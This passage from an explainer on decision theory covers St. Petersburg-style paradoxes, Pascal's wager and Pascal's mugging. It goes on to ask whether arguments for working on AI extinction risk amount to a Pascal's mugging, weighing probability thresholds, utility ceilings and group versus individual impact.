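Their example is Lin, who values every dollar equally and owns a ticket to the game. Someone across town offers to swap it for a ticket to a second game, played with a different coin, and to add $100. The journey costs only $50, so Lin goes. On arrival she learns that the second ticket has paid $16. Her own unplayed ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she refuses the swap and goes home $50 poorer. She would have refused whatever the second ticket had paid, because every possible payment is finite. Following her preferences led to a loss she could have avoided by staying at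 home.

Lin violates a principle that extends a standard one to infinitely many cases. Under this principle, one option is better overall than another if it is at least as good whatever the answer to some question is, and better for some answer. Lin prefers the first ticket given any result for the second, and the second given any result for the first, so the principle would require her to prefer each ticket to the other, which is impossible. Some philosophers reply that a person's choices at different times are like the moves of different players, so a bad sequence of choices needn't involve any mistake. Russell and Isaacs answer that this reply would equally undermine the standard principle for finitely many cases.

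They prove that people who satisfy the extended principle also satisfy Limitedness. Limitedness forbids any infinite sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, measured from a fixed starting point. For someone like Lin, prizes of $2, $4, $8 and so on form such a sequence, but a single infinite prize does not.

In Pascal's wager, we can describe each option by two numbers, the chance of heaven and the chance of a good earthly life. We compare the first numbers and use the second only to break ties. Wagering for God is then better whenever p is above zero, and a 0.9 chance of heaven is better than a 0.1 chance. These preferences satisfy Limitedness because a chance can't keep doubling without passing 1.

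The theory excludes the game and keeps an infinite prize, but it doesn't fit Jordan's picture of heaven as an endless series of equally happy moments. If those moments simply add up, stays of 2, 4, 8 and more days in heaven form the kind of sequence that Limitedness forbids. A Pascalian who accepts Limitedness needs another account of why heaven is infinitely good, perhaps that it is a different kind of good from any number of happy days.

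Limitedness also has unwelcome consequences for ordinary prudence. Russell and Isaacs describe Methuselah, who would give up a sure dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if it offered enough extra years. That seems reasonable, but Limitedness forbids it if no finite lifespan is infinitely better than a dollar. Russell and Isaacs admit they are "not sure what to think".

Limitedness doesn't exclude the capped game either, because it forbids only infinite sequences. A person can satisfy it while valuing money in proportion to its amount up to 2^1,000,001 dollars and placing no value on any money beyond that. Such a person should still pay a million dollars to play.

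### Dominance when other things are uncertain

Tarsney's rule, which forbids an option only when another option stochastically dominates it, permits people to refuse the capped game. But it also permits them to refuse the original game and any wager that has an earthly cost, so it doesn't separate the original game from the wager.

The rule is stricter when both options offer the infinite reward. In one case from *Exceeding Expectations*, a person who misses heaven gets 10 units under either option, and must prefer a 10% chance of heaven to a 1% chance. Tarsney presents this as a reply to Duff's problem, but it works only if believers give up no earthly happiness. If they do, tossing a coin to decide whether to wager offers a better chance of keeping that happiness, so wagering outright no longer dominates.

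Uncertainty about the rest of a person's life can make the rule more demanding. In Tarsney's example, another Methuselah chooses between 100 happy years for certain and a 10% chance of 1,500. Neither option dominates the other. But if a box will later add or subtract a random number of years, often thousands, the safe option no longer guarantees 100 happy years. The gamble then gives Methuselah a better chance of reaching any given total, so the rule requires it.

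The same effect sets a minimum sacrifice that a person must be willing to make for Pascal's wager. For a 1% chance of an infinite reward, and one particular distribution of background uncertainty with a scale of 1,000 units, Tarsney calculates that this minimum is slightly more than 10 units. The ordinary rule would require about the same sacrifice for a 1% chance of a finite reward of 1,000 units. People may refuse the wager if it requires a larger sacrifice, even though the possible reward is infinite. The St. Petersburg game also has a finite price that people must be willing to pay, and they may refuse to play if it costs more.

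Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it "absurd" to leave the merits of two options undefined whenever neither dominates. He suggests using expected value, with dominance as a backup when expected values fail. If an infinite expectation counts as a failure, then under his proposal a person who values each dollar equally must pay $1 million to play the capped game, because its expectation is finite and slightly higher than that fee. Strangely, the same person may refuse the uncapped game at that price, although it pays at least as much in every case and might pay more.

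## What the test says about Pascal's mugging and AI risk

Like Saka's capped game, Pascal's mugging produces absurd advice without any infinite value, but it needs only one finite promise. Critics sometimes say that the argument for guarding humanity against extinction by AI is a Pascal's mugging.

### A mugger with finite powers

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), where a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The carets are a notation for huge numbers. 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3^^^^3 is far larger. Yudkowsky was considering a formal version of Occam's razor, in which a hypothesis is less probable the longer the computer program needed to describe it. A short program can describe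 a gigantic number, so the lives at stake can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. He would not have paid, but he had no theory that explained why, and he worried that an AI built to follow the calculation would pay.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the problem into a dialogue with Pascal as the victim. The mugger has forgotten to bring a gun, so he offers a deal: if Pascal hands over his wallet now, he will get back ten times its value tomorrow. When Pascal refuses, the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times. Pascal sensibly answers that the bigger promise is harder to believe. He might put the chance of receiving 100 livres at one in 1,000, but the chance of receiving 20,000 much lower. The mugger then claims to have magical powers, and asks how likely it is that this is true and that he will keep any promise he makes, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion,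 or 1/10^16.

That answer costs him the wallet, because it fixes the probability before the mugger names the prize. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, which counts as 1 unit of utility. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, so the expected utility of paying is

(10^18 × 1/10^16) − 1 = 99.

Pascal wonders whether he has become confused about infinity, and the mugger assures him that the powers on offer are "strictly finite". For any fixed positive probability, some finite prize is large enough to make paying the mugger worthwhile in expectation. Jordan's advice to give up infinite utilities therefore doesn't protect Pascal from the mugger's argument.

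If Pascal had started with one chance in 1,000 of getting 100 livres and halved his estimate of the probability whenever the promise doubled, as in the St. Petersburg game, every promise would have been worth a tenth of a livre and he would have kept his ten livres. Yudkowsky's version of Occam's razor doesn't allow this, because a program needs hardly any extra code to name a bigger number. Yudkowsky considered a further penalty for hypotheses that need a lot of computation, but this penalty would also favor the idea that galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop.

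### Which resolutions stop the mugger

Bostrom's Pascal has no ceiling on his utility and no aversion to risk. If his utility had a ceiling of 2^20 happy days, the mugger's offer would be worth about a ten-billionth of a day to him, and a bigger promise would not raise that value. He would still keep his wallet with a ceiling as high as 2^53 days. With a ceiling of 2^54 he would hand it over, although he would pay only 55 units for the St. Petersburg game.

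Buffon's rule of ignoring probabilities below 1 in 10,000 also stops the mugger, since Pascal's estimate of the chance that he will deliver is a trillion times smaller. The mugger can overcome a penalty for risk by promising more. If Pascal squares the probability, the 10^18 days are worth a hundred-trillionth of a day, but a promise of 10^34 days is again worth 100 days. Squaring fails in the same way in the St. Petersburg game when the prizes are 4^n, and Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every weighting in Buchak's theory has this weakness unless utility has a ceiling. Doubts about whether anyone could deliver the prize don't help, because Pascal's estimate already includes them.

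Jordan's argument for giving "cooked-up" theologies a probability of zero would also work here, since Bostrom's mugger claims to come from the Seventh Dimension and Pascal has little evidence for this besides the mugger's word.

Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) makes this harder by leaving out the magic. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a plague to end humanity. The stranger says the brewery that makes Pascal's beer is developing the vaccine but is £2 short on its electricity bill, so Pascal must buy the stranger a pint. Pascal gives the plague one chance in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million, or one in a quadrillion for both. If ten quadrillion people could live in the future, the pint saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity will almost certainly die out some other way, but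 even if the chance of that is 99%, the pint still saves a tenth of a life in expectation, which is cheap at £2. Laboratories can make dangerous diseases, so it is hard to justify a probability of exactly zero.

### The cost of refusing

Beckstead and Thomas begin with a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the reward by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each seems worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of living any longer.

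Someone who wants to avoid this result must refuse one of the swaps, or deny that a series of improvements always ends with something better than the starting point. With Buffon's threshold, they refuse the 9,206th swap, where the probability first falls below 1 in 10,000. They do so no matter how much they would gain, even though they have already traded a certain year for a chance barely above the threshold over the previous 9,205 swaps. Petra Kosonen, a philosopher who has studied such thresholds, says in the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* that people who ignore the very best and very worst outcomes can also end up paying for something they could have kept for free.

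A ceiling on utility creates different problems. Suppose 10^10 happy years bring a person very close to the ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas compare two bets on a fair coin. The first gives 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The ceiling can make the first bet better, since the extra happy years add almost no utility. The value of helping people now would also depend on how much good had already happened in distant galaxies, because that good might have brought the total close to the ceiling.

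Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) concludes that such consequences are worse than accepting the gamble. In one of his cases, $2,000 can go to bednets, which will certainly save one life, or to research with a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. He admits that choosing the research seems wrong to him too, but thinks intuition is unreliable here. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance.

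Accepting such gambles in general leads back to Pascal's wager. Suppose a person would give up any sure good for any chance of a finite prize, however tiny the chance, if the prize is large enough. The same chance of an infinite prize is at least as good. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that this person must prefer any chance of an infinite prize to any finite certainty, which is what the infinite wager needs. But a person can accept the infinite wager without accepting all these finite gambles. On the theory that Russell and Isaacs describe, a person can put a limit on the value of finite goods and rank heaven above all of them. That person can refuse Bostrom's mugger, but would have to pay a mugger whose promise raised the chance of heaven by any amount.

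### The charge against AI-risk arguments

*Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), the text of a debate speech, compares the fear that AI will destroy humanity with Pascal's wager and calls the evidence for this risk negligible. Philosophy Now's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* treats Pascal's argument as one answer to the question of how probable a catastrophe must be to outweigh AI's benefits.

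Ozy Brennan replies in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* that the probabilities are far too high for the comparison to hold. People working in AI safety gave Brennan figures such as 10%, 20% or 50% for human extinction within a decade, and none of them argued from a one-in-a-sextillion chance. Brennan's own guess is about 1%, roughly the share of people with red hair.

Estimates reported in 2026 are similar. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), Franzen reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), Pinker reports that the blogger Scott Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Franzen and Pinker both reject the alarm, and these figures are personal judgments that may be badly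 wrong. But even if Hubinger's estimate is 100 times too high, the chance is still about 1 in 1,000, well above Buffon's threshold. So the dispute over how likely catastrophe is depends mostly on evidence, and the resolutions of the St. Petersburg paradox don't settle it.

Jordan's 1998 article does not discuss AI. In its most relevant passage, Jordan defends the finite wager by comparing it with precautions against global warming. The argument for those precautions is that the possible harm is so great that it is prudent to act without conclusive evidence. Jordan thought people could dispute the probabilities in this argument but saw "nothing objectionable in its decision-theoretic structure". An argument for precautions against a 5% risk from AI has the same structure. Like Jordan's finite wager, it would not persuade people who think the outcome very improbable.

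### Which probability the threshold applies to

Even if the risk of catastrophe is high, one person may not be able to do much about it. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, argues that whether something is a Pascal's mugging depends on the probability of making a difference. In his example, God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger offers to rig the toss for heaven in exchange for a wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but the chance that paying will prevent it is tiny, so the offer is still a Pascal's mugging.

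Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5%, and one person's career would lower it by one in a billion, to 4.9999999%. With eight billion people alive, that career saves eight lives in expectation.

A ceiling on utility need not change this. At 20,000 happy days per life, the figure Balfour's mugger uses, eight billion lives come to 1.6 × 10^14 days. A ceiling of 2^50 days, about 1.1 × 10^15, would still count those lives in full. Under the same ceiling, the offer from Bostrom's mugger is worth only a tenth of a day in expectation, so he gets nothing. The ceiling does affect arguments that rely on future generations. It cuts the value of Balfour's pint from ten lives to about one day.

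The 5% chance of catastrophe is above Buffon's threshold and the one-in-a-billion reduction is below it, so the result depends on which of them the threshold applies to. Buffon applied it to the chance of an outcome. The chance of catastrophe is far above the threshold whether or not the person takes up the career, so the tiny reduction counts in full. But by the same reasoning, Pascal must also take Thornley's stranger seriously, since heaven and hell each have a chance of about one half. Lowering a risk by one in a billion would also matter when the risk is 5%, but not when the whole risk is one in a billion.

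Applying the threshold to the difference one person makes lets us ignore the stranger, but it also rules out the career. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, warns that views which undermine the case for working on humanity's long-term future tend also to undermine the case for voting, wearing a seatbelt and building safer nuclear reactors. If a million people each had a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing the catastrophe, and their efforts added up, together they would lower the risk by 0.1%. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses the same figure for what mathematicians might achieve and calculates that it would save more than eight million lives in expectation. If each of the million people ignored their own contribution, none of those lives would be saved.

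The threshold could instead apply to what a group achieves together. In this table, the threshold is 1 in 10,000, the group has a million members, and Thornley's stranger has the same 1 in 10 quadrillion chance as Bostrom's mugger.

| Threshold applies to | Bostrom's mugger | Thornley's stranger | A career in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance of the outcome | Refuse | Pay, if the stakes are high enough | Counts |
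| The difference one person makes | Refuse | Refuse | Ignored |
| The difference the group makes | Refuse | Refuse | Counts |

The answers in the last row are the most plausible, but they depend on who belongs to the group. The same career counts when grouped with a million others but not when grouped with 50,000, because the combined effect of 50,000 careers is only 1 in 20,000. Buffon's threshold had the same problem when one theology was divided into a thousand.

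The choice is easier when the group itself decides. A commenter replying to Thornley on the forum LessWrong argues that the debate is usually about what society should do, and that a high risk then does answer the charge of Pascal's mugging, provided society can reduce that risk. A government deciding whether to sign a treaty on AI should ask how much the treaty would change the risk, and that change could be far more than 1 in 10,000.

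The test would still exclude the career unless its threshold fell below one in a billion. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the chance of a planet-killing asteroid at between one in a million and one in ten million per century, and its author thinks most people are glad that someone is dealing with the risk. The author thinks Pascalian worries don't apply to probabilities of one in a million or above. A threshold of one in a million would still exclude a career with one chance in a billion.

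Thornley thinks the chance is much higher than that, because most people are only a few steps away from someone who can influence a president or the head of an AI company. But work meant to reduce the risk can also increase it, and people in the field disagree about which projects do. Anyone choosing such a career therefore has to estimate the chance of preventing a catastrophe minus the chance of causing one.
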